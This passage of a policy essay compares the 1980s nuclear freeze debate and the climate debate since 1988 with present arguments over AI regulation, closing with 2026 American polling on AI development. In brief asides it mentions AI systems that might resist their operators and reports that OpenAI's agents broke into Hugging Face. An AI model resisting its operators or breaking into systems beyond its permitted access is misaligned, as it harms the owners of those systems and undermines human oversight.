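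The group accepted part of the campaign's case. It thought partial freezes might help, such as a cap on strategic warheads, of which each side had about 11,000. It also opposed the B-1 bomber and any anti-missile weapons that might break the 1972 arms treaty. But it rejected the complete freeze as too hard to verify and supported new American missiles in Europe. Lane reports in *Ivy Students, Faculty Split on Nukes* that the group's members disagreed sharply about the MX, and the book makes no recommendation on it.

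Some of these positions rest on good arguments that don't depend on the positions being centrist. The group also doubted Reagan's proposal for deep cuts, because having fewer weapons is not automatically safer. If the United States halved its force, an enemy planning a surprise attack might have to find fewer than ten submarines.

The choice of extremes is easier to criticise. The Harvard Crimson's admiring review, *Nukes Without Illusions*, places the book between Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the writer Jonathan Schell, who wanted humanity to "reinvent politics" and abolish nuclear weapons. Forsberg's freeze, which would have left every existing warhead in place, was a fairly moderate proposal on that scale and far more popular than either man's position. The Wilson Quarterly made the point by printing the caption "Oh, sure, you'll always have your fringe element" above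 the figure of three-quarters support.

The reviewer suspected that writing as a group had made the authors more centrist. Working alone, Samuel Huntington might have written a more hawkish book and Stanley Hoffmann a more dovish one. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian and disarmament advocate, thought the project wasted good minds and lent Harvard's authority to the language of nuclear strategy.

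### The Scowcroft Commission and the MX

Supporters of the MX missile had failed for a decade to settle where to put it, because a missile in a fixed silo is a target. In November 1982 Reagan proposed packing the silos so closely together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those arriving after them. Critics called the plan "dunce pack", and the House refused the money two weeks later. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze movement with stimulating this defeat, and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. The weakness of the basing plan must also have contributed, and Congress held up the money without cancelling the missile.

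Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. Its report, by the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), warned against two temptations, "blinking at" the devastation of modern war and refusing to acknowledge "the emptiness of life under modern totalitarianism". It then recommended three things as a package:

1. The United States should put 100 MX missiles in existing silos.
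2. It should develop a small missile with a single warhead, soon nicknamed Midgetman.
3. Arms control should limit warheads instead of launchers.

The second and third items rest on simple arithmetic. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If the silo holds an MX missile, those two warheads destroy ten. If it holds a single-warhead missile, they destroy only one, so the attacker depletes its own arsenal faster than its victim's and has less to gain by striking first in a crisis. Treaties that counted launchers had increased the incentive to strike first, because they encouraged each side to put as many warheads as possible on every missile.

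The commission agreed with the campaign that nuclear war would be a "tragedy of unparalleled scope" and that arms control was essential. But it rejected the campaign's proposed halt to all new weapons because this would also have banned the small missile it considered safer.

The first item was the problem, because the MX was the kind of missile the commission wanted both countries to abandon, and it would sit in the same vulnerable silos. The commission argued that the Soviets would give up their large missiles only if the United States had some to trade away. Miller, in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, calls this plausible and impossible to disprove, but doubts that 100 MX missiles would give the United States much leverage against more than 600 large Soviet ones. He concludes that the findings "seem to be a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more". Supporters of the missile would get it at once,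 but what everyone else was promised depended on the Pentagon, the Kremlin and future budgets.

Advocates on both sides were dissatisfied with the package. The Federation of American Scientists called it an arms control "scam", and the Heritage Foundation titled its conservative response *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983). Dissatisfaction on both sides doesn't show that a compromise is fair, although politicians often treat it as if it did. The package did succeed politically. *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described "a sea change in the terms of debate", and the House approved the money six weeks after the report.

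Miller was right to distrust the promises, since Midgetman never entered service. But the MX's supporters didn't get everything they wanted either. Zwart (2012) recounts how a military plan for 200 MX missiles in protected bases shrank to 50 in vulnerable silos.

### Build-down

The most direct rival to the freeze came from William Cohen, a Republican senator, who proposed in January 1983 that a country eliminate two older strategic weapons for every new one it deployed. In April he and two colleagues, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Charles Percy, wrote to Reagan supporting the Scowcroft report and asking him to adopt the idea, which now applied to warheads. The letter appears in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

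Build-down would have stopped arsenals from growing, as the freeze campaign wanted, but it still allowed new weapons, which the campaign wanted to end. It could even sound more ambitious than a freeze, because a country with 10,000 warheads that deployed 1,000 new ones would have to scrap 2,000, leaving it with 9,000, while a freeze would leave it with 10,000. But the new warheads might be much more accurate, and accuracy was what made a first strike conceivable.

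The two-for-one rule was also less even-handed than it looked, because it would have required much deeper cuts from the side that modernised second. According to a secret analysis of Cohen's original version, since published by the Office of the Historian, the United States had at most 2,273 missiles and bombers that counted. Deploying 830 new ones would mean retiring 1,660, leaving a total of 1,443. The Soviets had about 2,400 and had already modernised them, so they could stop there and keep their total.

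Reagan added build-down to his negotiating position in October 1983. At the end of that month, the Senate rejected the freeze and signalled its support for build-down, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). This is the clearest case in the debate of a middle proposal being available when legislators rejected a stronger one. It fits the experiments in which a more extreme demand makes a milder one attractive, but a Republican Senate would probably have rejected the freeze even without an alternative.

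Building the MX and trading it away also proved to be different aims. In June the administration had told senators that it would scrap the missile only if the Soviet Union gave up its medium and heavy missiles. Cohen called that impractical, according to the Wyoming State Tribune's *Congress Is Told MX Won't Be Scrapped* (1983).

### Hawks, doves and owls

Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, all of Harvard, published *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* in 1985. Two of them had worked on the earlier Harvard book. They summarised their argument that July in *Of Hawks, Doves*, an article in The New York Times. Hawks, they wrote, fear that weakness will tempt an aggressor, as it tempted Hitler after Munich, while doves fear that a buildup will provoke one, as the American oil embargo provoked Japan in 1941. They argued that policy should "steer a middle course between the dangers of temptation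 and provocation".

So far this is ordinary centrist framing, but their main argument was that both camps had overlooked the most likely cause of war. Leaders might stumble into war as they had in 1914, through stress, muddled communications, false alarms or subordinates they couldn't control. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed over Soviet territory. It hardly matters whether a president has 5,000 warheads or 10,000 if he orders a launch because of a faulty warning.

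Based on this diagnosis, the owls wanted more hotlines, regular talks on preventing crises, and tamper-proof sensors in each other's missile fields. The United States could also act alone by putting electronic locks on naval nuclear weapons and moving short-range nuclear artillery back from the German border. These measures were cheap and would have been sensible whichever camp was right about the arms race. The owls are a good example of a third position whose strength comes from a separate argument about the danger.

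The owls' account of the doves was a little unfair, however, because Forsberg had already argued that a freeze would reduce the risk of launches caused by mistaken warnings. Feiveson and von Hippel (1983), in *The Nuclear Freeze*, cite a 1980 report to Congress that explains why. If the Soviets feared that new American missiles could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, they might adopt a policy of launching as soon as their radar showed an attack, and a false alarm could then start a war. A freeze would have stopped the kind of weapons that increased the risk of accidents, even if the number of weapons may not affect that risk much.

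*The Nuclear Seduction* may err in the other direction. It argues that since at least the mid-1960s, the arms race had little to do with the risk of nuclear war, which came from actual crises and conflicts. On that view, the campaign and Reagan spent years arguing about the wrong thing. The owls came close to agreeing, since they wanted to avoid any war between the two alliances, including a conventional one.

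Some accounts left out part of the owls' position. The op-ed had said that hawks and doves both "possess part of the truth", but the Harvard Crimson's *Trio Addresses Weapons Strategy* described them as "two extremist factions" and the owls' agenda as a compromise. The owls had said that the number of missiles was not the main issue, so their agenda was not a midpoint between more missiles and fewer. Keller understood them better in *Hawks, doves and owls*, where he compared the usual debate to watching two hot rods race towards each other and discussing their horsepower.

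### Nuclear winter

On 31 October 1983, the day the Senate rejected the freeze, Carl Sagan and other scientists opened a conference in Washington on a newly identified danger of nuclear war. Their computer model suggested that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill whole continents, including countries that had not been bombed. Sagan (1983) wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims if people are to take them seriously.

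That standard was hard to meet, because nobody could test the effects of a nuclear war by experiment. In 1985 Weinberger's Defense Department accepted that nuclear winter was possible and told Congress that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Disarmament campaigners had drawn the opposite conclusion. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that better models produced milder cooling, and considered the most apocalyptic outcome very unlikely. They still expected serious damage to the climate, and a large nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people even without it. The correction was normal science, but it affected the most publicized part of the warning.

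### What the campaign achieved

Wittner thinks the campaign won in the end. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argues that protest pushed the administration towards talks. Some of the best evidence comes from Reagan's officials. His communications director recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. George Shultz, the secretary of state, remembered Reagan saying in autumn 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

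Those recollections are persuasive about the pressure but less so about the treaties. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that historians of Reagan play down the movement while its former members dominate the writing about it. He also questions how much credit Wittner gives the movement. At a Wilson Center event, a retired arms control negotiator and a former government historian broadly accepted Wittner's thesis but disagreed with him on important points.

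The political scientist David Meyer argues that politicians took up the freeze, diluted it and drew its supporters back into ordinary politics. The House amendments and build-down fit this account well. *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, an encyclopedia entry, likewise describes Reagan changing the debate by offering proposals that went beyond the freeze. The movement never won a freeze, and press coverage fell quickly after 1983. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan was re-elected easily.

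A movement's demands can still affect policy after a government absorbs them. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviets removed theirs. That evening a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners," according to the History News Network. The administration had borrowed the slogan to weaken the protesters, and few expected Moscow to agree. Six years later the two governments signed a treaty on almost those terms.

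Arms treaties became possible because the Soviet Union had changed. None was signed in the years when the antinuclear campaign was strongest. They came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the movement was already shrinking. Wittner replies that Western peace groups had influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him saying so to an American newspaper in 1988. Gorbachev had reasons to flatter the peace movement, but he also met its leaders often and halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, as they had urged.

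On this evidence, the freeze campaign changed what Reagan said, probably made him more willing to negotiate, and helped delay the MX missile. It did not stop any class of weapon by itself, partly because of the moderate alternatives. The treaties also depended on Gorbachev, and nobody can test whether Reagan would have been as ready to negotiate with him without the campaign.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

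The nuclear arms and AI debates both concern a disaster that most people think unlikely in any given year and that nobody can rehearse. In both, experts disagree about the danger, and a rival state might cheat on any agreement. The Harvard group's main objection to the freeze, that nobody could verify it, is also a main objection to an international halt on superintelligence. Scowcroft's objection also applies, since a halt might stop work on safer designs. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles the owls' proposals. But the owls used "loss of control" to mean that leaders might lose control of events, not that a machine might resist its operators.

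Nuclear weapons already existed, more than 50,000 of them by 1985. Scientists knew their short-range effects from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and more than 150 American atmospheric tests, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation notes, although the effects on the climate were uncertain. Scowcroft, Cohen and the owls could therefore take for granted that nuclear war would be catastrophic and argue about remedies. Centrist politicians can still doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and several have expressed that doubt.

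The proposed nuclear freeze had an obvious stopping point because the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal forces. Each could also count the other's missile silos by satellite. A halt on AI development would lock in whatever lead one country had, and inspectors would find training runs much harder to detect than missile silos.

Private companies built the MX missile, but their only customer was the federal government, so the House could delay it in December 1982 by cutting $988 million from the defense budget. AI companies sell to the public and raise their own money. A legislature that wants to stop a dangerous model therefore has to pass a law against a product that many voters use and like.

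## The climate debate since 1988

In the summer of 1988, during a severe North American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that people were already warming the planet. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, warned that year that humanity might have begun "a massive experiment with the system of the planet itself". Over the next two decades, journalists, politicians and economists each developed a middle position on global warming. Enough time has passed to compare those positions with later emissions and temperatures.

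### Equal space in the newspapers

Journalists create false balance when they give two sides equal standing and the evidence doesn't justify it. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of the problem, searched the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post for news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002. It found 3,543 and analysed a random sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

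| How the article treated the cause of warming | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and purely natural ones | 53% |
| Both views, with emphasis on human causes | 35% |
| Both views, with emphasis on doubt about human causes | 6% |
| Human causes only | 6% |

In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised human causes, as scientists did. By 1990 a small group of sceptics had become regular sources, and reporters were quoting government officials more often than scientists. A 1995 Washington Post story paired the president of the Maldives, who feared rising seas, with an astrophysicist who expected the greenhouse theory to become "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century". Readers could not tell from that pairing how few climate scientists agreed with the astrophysicist.

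Reporters had an innocent reason to write this way. A reporter on deadline who can't judge a scientific claim can at least quote someone who disputes it. Some companies saw this as an opportunity. In 1998 the press obtained a draft plan by oil companies and their allies to recruit and train sympathetic scientists. The companies and their allies intended to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

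Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles on what to do about warming. In 78 per cent, reporters gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or compulsory ones. The researchers called this bias too, because scientists broadly agreed that mandatory action was necessary. That part of the study is weaker, because physicists can show that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but whether to tax it also depends on what people are willing to give up. The journalist John Fleck made this objection on his blog. In a later post on Inkstain (2008), he accepted that false balance about the science was real but criticised the study for mixing the scientific question with the policy one.

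Fleck also doubted that the coverage had misled the public. In Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), he pointed to surveys in which Americans already strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. But people can accept a finding and still underestimate how many experts support it. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people exactly how many experts took each side of a question. Reading one comment from each side still made a lopsided split seem more even to them.

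False balance about the cause of warming has since become much rarer. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) analysed 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the cause, 90 per cent presented it accurately, about 6 per cent gave false balance and 4 per cent dismissed or played down the human role. Accuracy was lowest in 2010 (82 per cent), after hackers had released climate scientists' emails, and highest in 2015 (96 per cent), the year of the Paris Agreement.

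The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the later one included opinion pieces and readers' letters and left out the Wall Street Journal. Some newspapers also lagged well behind, with figures of 71 per cent for Canada's National Post and 73 per cent for Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday. McAllister and colleagues also cite a 2020 study which found that three American newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those supporting it. A newspaper can state the science correctly in every article and still favour one side when choosing whom to quote about policy.

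### "No regrets" and the Luntz memo

George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to "fight the greenhouse effect with the White House effect". Two years later, facing criticism at a UN climate conference in Geneva, his government defended a "no regrets" policy. As Boykoff and Boykoff recount, the government argued that because the evidence was unclear, it should take no strong measures it might later regret.

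A sensible version of this policy can start with insulating houses, which saves money whatever happens to the climate, while scientists work on the remaining questions. But a government that takes only measures worth taking anyway is doing what it would do if the danger didn't exist, so it gains no extra protection. The same problem affects AI policies that consist entirely of measures with other benefits, such as better cybersecurity, if preventing loss of control turns out to require something more.

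Climate research never seemed to be finished. In December 2002, officials in George W. Bush's administration called for another decade of research before the government committed to anything beyond voluntary measures. American emissions kept rising until the mid-2000s.

In a memo that The New Republic dates to 2002, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans on how to talk about climate policy. He wrote that the scientific debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed", according to a Guardian report reprinted in CorpWatch's *USA*. He therefore advised Republicans to keep making the lack of certainty "a primary issue".

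Much of his other advice was about sounding moderate. He preferred "climate change" to "global warming" because it was less frightening. One focus-group participant said "climate change" sounded like going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. He advised Republicans to call themselves conservationists, since many voters thought of environmentalists as extremists, and to promise a "common sense" policy. He also told them to talk about clean air and water before arguing against any regulation. Luntz thought economic objections, which the party usually led with, were the least effective with ordinary voters.

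Moderate vocabulary suited the opposite policy equally well, so voters can learn almost nothing about what a politician will do from a call for balance and common sense. In a 2006 interview, Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, Luntz said that his beliefs had changed and that he would no longer include the passage on scientific uncertainty. Asked what language he would use to promote environmental protection, he recommended "a balanced approach" and "a common-sense approach". Luntz (2019), in *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz*, told a committee of Senate Democrats that climate change was happening and urged them to drop "much of the most extreme language".

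The memo's influence is hard to judge. The Frontline interviewer said that the Bush administration had followed it "like the Bible", but Luntz replied that he didn't work for the administration and had done most of the research in the 1990s. His preferred term, the milder "climate change", may even have worked against him. In a survey experiment published in 2011 by the psychologist Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues, 60 per cent of Republicans accepted that "climate change" was real, but only 44 per cent accepted that "global warming" was.

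### Discourses of delay

Politicians who accept the science can still argue for doing little. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) collected 12 such arguments from their own expertise, testimony to the Massachusetts legislature, and news coverage in four countries. They sorted the arguments into four groups, each answering "no" to a different question about climate action. The last column of the table below lists the closest matches in the AI speeches of 2025 and 2026.

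| Group and question | Arguments | Closest match on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility: is it our job to act? | Individuals should change their habits; others emit more; others would take advantage of us | Solomon: a "waste of time" for Canada to go it alone |
| Push non-transformative solutions: are big changes necessary? | Technology will fix it; the fossil fuel industry is part of the solution; we already have impressive targets; voluntary measures are enough | Lloyd: leading AI development will "keep us safest of all"; Trump: companies "policing each other" |
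| Emphasise the downsides: is it worth the cost? | Policy hurts the poor; it threatens living standards; going further would lose public support | British ministers: legislate "without stifling innovation" |
| Surrender: is it still possible? | Society can't change that much; it is already too late | Amodei, January 2026: stopping AI is untenable |

Arguments about responsibility and for mild solutions come up most often in the AI speeches. Baroness Lloyd's argument closely resembles the oil industry's, since in both the people making the product offer more of it as the protection. No minister said it was too late to act. One common AI argument, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, has no close equivalent among the 12 climate arguments.

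An argument about AI can resemble one used to delay climate action without being wrong. Lamb and colleagues accept that the climate arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Some are also stronger when applied to AI. An Australian politician said that other countries would emit more if Australia stopped, but each tonne that Australia avoids still reduces warming a little if others don't replace it. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, one country's restraint might achieve much less.

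Critics thought the catalogue made it too easy to dismiss opponents. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, discuss an objection by Géraldine Pflieger and Kari De Pryck that someone who says a carbon tax will hurt the poor may want to block the tax or to improve it. Lamb and Mattila suggest judging the speaker's intent by their interests, behaviour and track record. They think the strongest evidence might be an outright statement of intent to mislead. A gap between words and actions also counts, as when ExxonMobil discussed the risks of climate change internally and played them down in public.

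Narayan's claim that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence seems to overstate his government's policy, given its plans for more computing capacity. Trump's rhetoric, by contrast, understated his administration's actions. He called the danger a hoax three months after his Commerce Department had forced two AI models off the market.

The psychologist Paul Stern argued in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (2020) that people who want strong action can also cause delay, for example by insisting on transformational change and rejecting anything incremental. An AI campaigner could make the same mistake by opposing incident reporting because only a worldwide ban would be enough.

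Arguments for delay may also persuade more people than outright denial. In DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), researchers say the broader public is more likely to engage with arguments that accept climate change but question whether acting is urgent or fair. If the same is true of AI, a minister who calls the danger serious but distant could do more to delay a law than a president who calls it a hoax.

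### Nordhaus and Stern

The American economist William Nordhaus reached his middle position by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the damage that the cuts would prevent. He concluded that governments should start gently and tighten later. In his 2008 book *A Question of Balance*, he calculated that the best carbon price would start at $27 per ton of carbon (about $7 per ton of carbon dioxide) and rise to $90 by 2050 and $200 by 2100.

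Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, recommended sharp and immediate cuts instead. He estimated that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of 5 to 20 per cent of consumption every year, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent of output.

The disagreement was largely about discounting, the method economists use to compare future costs with present ones. At a 3 per cent rate, £103 next year is worth £100 today. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives Stern's preferred rate as 1.4 per cent, much lower than the rates in earlier climate models. Nordhaus used about 5.5 per cent for the first half-century. Damage of $1 million a hundred years from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,700 at a constant 5.5 per cent, a roughly fiftyfold difference.

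Stern's discount rate had two parts. The first, 1.3 percentage points, reflected economic growth, because an extra pound matters less to richer descendants. The other 0.1 allowed for the chance that there would be no descendants. He saw no ethical reason to value people less merely because they are born later. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent implies a nearly 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a century, but this assumption got little attention in the argument about interest rates.

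Nordhaus replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's case for extreme immediate action would fail under a discount rate consistent with real market interest rates. If other investments earn 5.5 per cent, people can leave their descendants better off by making those investments first. He also imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01 per cent of world output every year from 2200. According to a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Stern's method would justify spending 15 per cent of the world's present consumption to remove it, which Nordhaus called "completely absurd".

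The wrinkle example is effective, but it depends on damage that continues forever. On Stern's assumptions, more than a third of the wrinkle's cost comes after the year 3200. Someone could reject that calculation because nobody can predict the economy of 3200, and still agree with Stern that a person born in 2100 matters as much as one born today.

Martin Weitzman of Harvard was sceptical of Stern's low rate, but in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2007) he pointed out that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they sound. Taking this uncertainty into account brings the result closer to Stern's. If 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be right, the average present value of that $1 million is about $127,000, whereas the midpoint rate of 3.45 per cent gives only $34,000. Averaging two economists' rates therefore gives a different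 result from giving their conclusions equal weight.

The gradual plan also assumed that governments would begin it. The United States has never adopted even a low national carbon price. In 2017 Nordhaus estimated the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 at $31, more than double the price his earlier plan had set for that year.

### Weitzman's extreme outcomes

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, then argued that both sides had concentrated too much on the likely outcomes. His argument has four steps:

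1. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Scientists have to estimate the range of possibilities from limited evidence, so the range itself is uncertain.
2. That extra uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a standard bell curve implies. Their probability still falls as they get worse, but slowly. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
3. The harm grows faster as outcomes get worse. Losing a tenth of their income is unpleasant for most people, whereas losing nearly all of it means starvation.
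4. Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If harm grows faster than probability shrinks, the rarest outcomes contribute the most, and the total has no limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step towards disaster is ten times as harmful as the one before. If each step is also a hundred times less likely, the steps add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected harm, which totals about 1.1, so an economist can safely ignore the worst cases. If each step is only five times less likely, the steps add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total depends almost entirely on where the economist stops counting.

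This is why Weitzman thought that uncertainty about catastrophe could matter more than the dispute over discounting. A modest policy justified by the most likely estimate of warming may be badly wrong even if that estimate is right.

The main objection, which Nordhaus developed, is that if any fat-tailed chance of ruin justifies unlimited spending, then asteroids do as well, and nobody can spend everything on each danger at once. The unlimited total also depends on treating the loss of civilisation as infinitely bad, whereas people accept small risks of death every day. Weitzman agreed that economists have to put some limit on the loss, but replied that the answer then depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set. The objection therefore rules out the infinite result, but it does not answer the warning about calculations that leave out extreme outcomes.

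Weitzman's argument led to more than steeper emission cuts. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he also tentatively supported research into fast geoengineering, meaning emergency methods of cooling the planet, regardless of what governments did about emissions.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the few other dangers with comparable worst cases. His reasoning applies to AI in that nobody can reliably bound the harm or its probability. Climate scientists have since used temperature records and evidence from the distant past to narrow the range of warming they expect from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but AI researchers have no comparable record of superintelligent systems to study.

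### The Climate Change Act

British parties showed that moderation can also produce binding law. Friends of the Earth began campaigning in 2005 for a law requiring emission cuts every year. David Cameron's Conservatives supported the idea, and the Labour government introduced a compromise bill with five-year limits instead of annual ones. On the advice of an independent committee, ministers then raised the 2050 target from a 60 per cent cut to 80 per cent. The House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008.

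The Climate Change Act left the choice of methods open, so a party could support it whether it preferred taxes, nuclear power or wind farms. The government must set each five-year limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, about 12 years ahead, and the Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on the government's progress. The courts can enforce the government's duties, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that ministers' plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful.

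In 2019 Theresa May's government tightened the 2050 target to net zero, meaning that Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. By 2024 emissions within Britain had fallen to about half their 1990 level, and the last coal power station had closed. Only part of that fall can be due to the Act, since power companies had begun switching from coal to gas in the 1990s. The figure also leaves out emissions from making the goods that Britain imports.

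The consensus lasted about 15 years. A centrist framing had helped pass the Act, but in September 2023 Rishi Sunak used one to loosen the policies under it. Five weeks before his speech on AI, he kept the net zero target but delayed the ban on new petrol cars. He described himself as standing between people who wanted to abandon net zero and people who wanted to go faster whatever the cost, and said both extremes were wrong. He called his approach "proportionate", a word he later used for his approach to AI.

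In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader of the opposition, promised to repeal the Act, which May called a "catastrophic mistake". Reform UK, the populist party to the Conservatives' right, also opposed net zero. The Act was still in force at the start of 2026. Because its limits were law, Badenoch would need a majority in Parliament to remove them, whereas a prime minister could drop a voluntary principle, such as Burnham's guardrails for AI, without a vote.

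An AI law based on the Act would lack the measurable target that made the Act enforceable. Officials can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a judge can ask whether a plan would meet the target, but nobody can yet measure how close a company is to losing control of its models. Parliament could still set legal duties that can be counted, such as the number of outside tests a model must pass.

### Cautious scientists

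Climate scientists had to decide how alarming to sound while critics were ready to exploit any mistake. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists had tended to "err on the side of least drama". They reviewed earlier comparisons of forecasts with events and found that assessments had underestimated several important changes more often than they had overestimated them. They attributed this to scientists' culture of restraint and their tendency to demand more proof for dramatic conclusions than for undramatic ones.

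Sea level is their clearest example. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the research, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster, because scientists couldn't model it well. The IPCC explained the omission, but anyone who copied only the numbers into a plan for a sea wall would have treated a poorly understood danger as zero.

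Understatement seems to have been a problem in some areas of climate science, particularly ice and sea level, but not throughout the field. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements. Ten were consistent with the measurements, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate. There were also exaggerations. The IPCC's 2007 report contained a plainly exaggerated claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and Hausfather and Glen Peters later criticised researchers for presenting a scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual".

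Cautious language probably helped the IPCC survive two decades of hostile scrutiny, but readers sometimes misunderstood it. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 per cent. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from its reports in 2009, they typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability. Opponents could also exploit honest admissions of doubt, as Luntz's advice shows.

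The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute handled uncertainty fairly well in their November 2026 letter, admitting it while warning that proof might come too late. A minister who quoted only the uncertainty would misrepresent their advice. Scientists can reduce that risk by giving the worst plausible case alongside the most likely one. Exaggerating would not help them, since sceptics can cite every failed prediction for years.

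### How far the charge of false balance applies to AI

By 2004 climate scientists had measured a rise in carbon dioxide since 1958 and a rise in temperature, and they understood the mechanism linking the two. McAllister and colleagues cite studies in which 97 per cent of relevant experts agreed that humans were contributing to climate change. AI researchers have measured trends in what models can do, but they have no comparable record of how often capable systems escape control. They also disagree about the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in 2023 was 5 per cent, but individual estimates ranged from almost zero to near certainty.

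A reporter who quotes one researcher who expects catastrophe and one who doubts it is therefore not necessarily misleading anyone. Leaving out the doubter could be the greater distortion. But if the two disagree about whether the chance is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, the story can easily leave the impression that it is zero, which the reporter can avoid by giving both estimates.

The charge of false balance applies fully to narrower claims. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" both describe alignment as unsolved. An article that gave Trump's word "hoax" the same weight as those points would repeat the mistake of 1990s climate coverage. Giving equal space to supporters and opponents of a moratorium would not be false balance, because even people who completely agreed about the danger would still have to decide how much to give up to reduce it.

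## What opinion surveys show about where the public stands

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran on 24–28 September 2026. In the poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were happy with the pace. A minister who stands halfway between campaigners for a halt and campaigners for no limits may give the false impression that a public like this one is spread evenly on either side.

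### Support for caution

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people a wider choice that month. It reports that 30 per cent of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated" and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, which leaves at most 23 per cent for the two other options. The median American therefore wanted a slowdown, which is close to what Dario Amodei asked for that September and far from Donald Trump's promise never to stifle AI.

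Some people may have chosen "slow down" because it looked like a compromise beside "stop". That can't explain the AP-NORC result, because that poll didn't offer stopping as an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Most respondents still favour caution when pollsters mention a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 per cent chose innovation. A year earlier, Gallup found that 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted to develop it as fast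 as possible. But the drawback in all these questions is slower AI, which many people would not count as a loss. A question about more expensive medicines or a Chinese lead in AI might get a different answer.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, but its survey *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a good format, asking voters to choose between rival policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and the option of no regulation always lost. On this evidence, a voluntary code, the usual middle option in government speeches, is looser than most American voters want.

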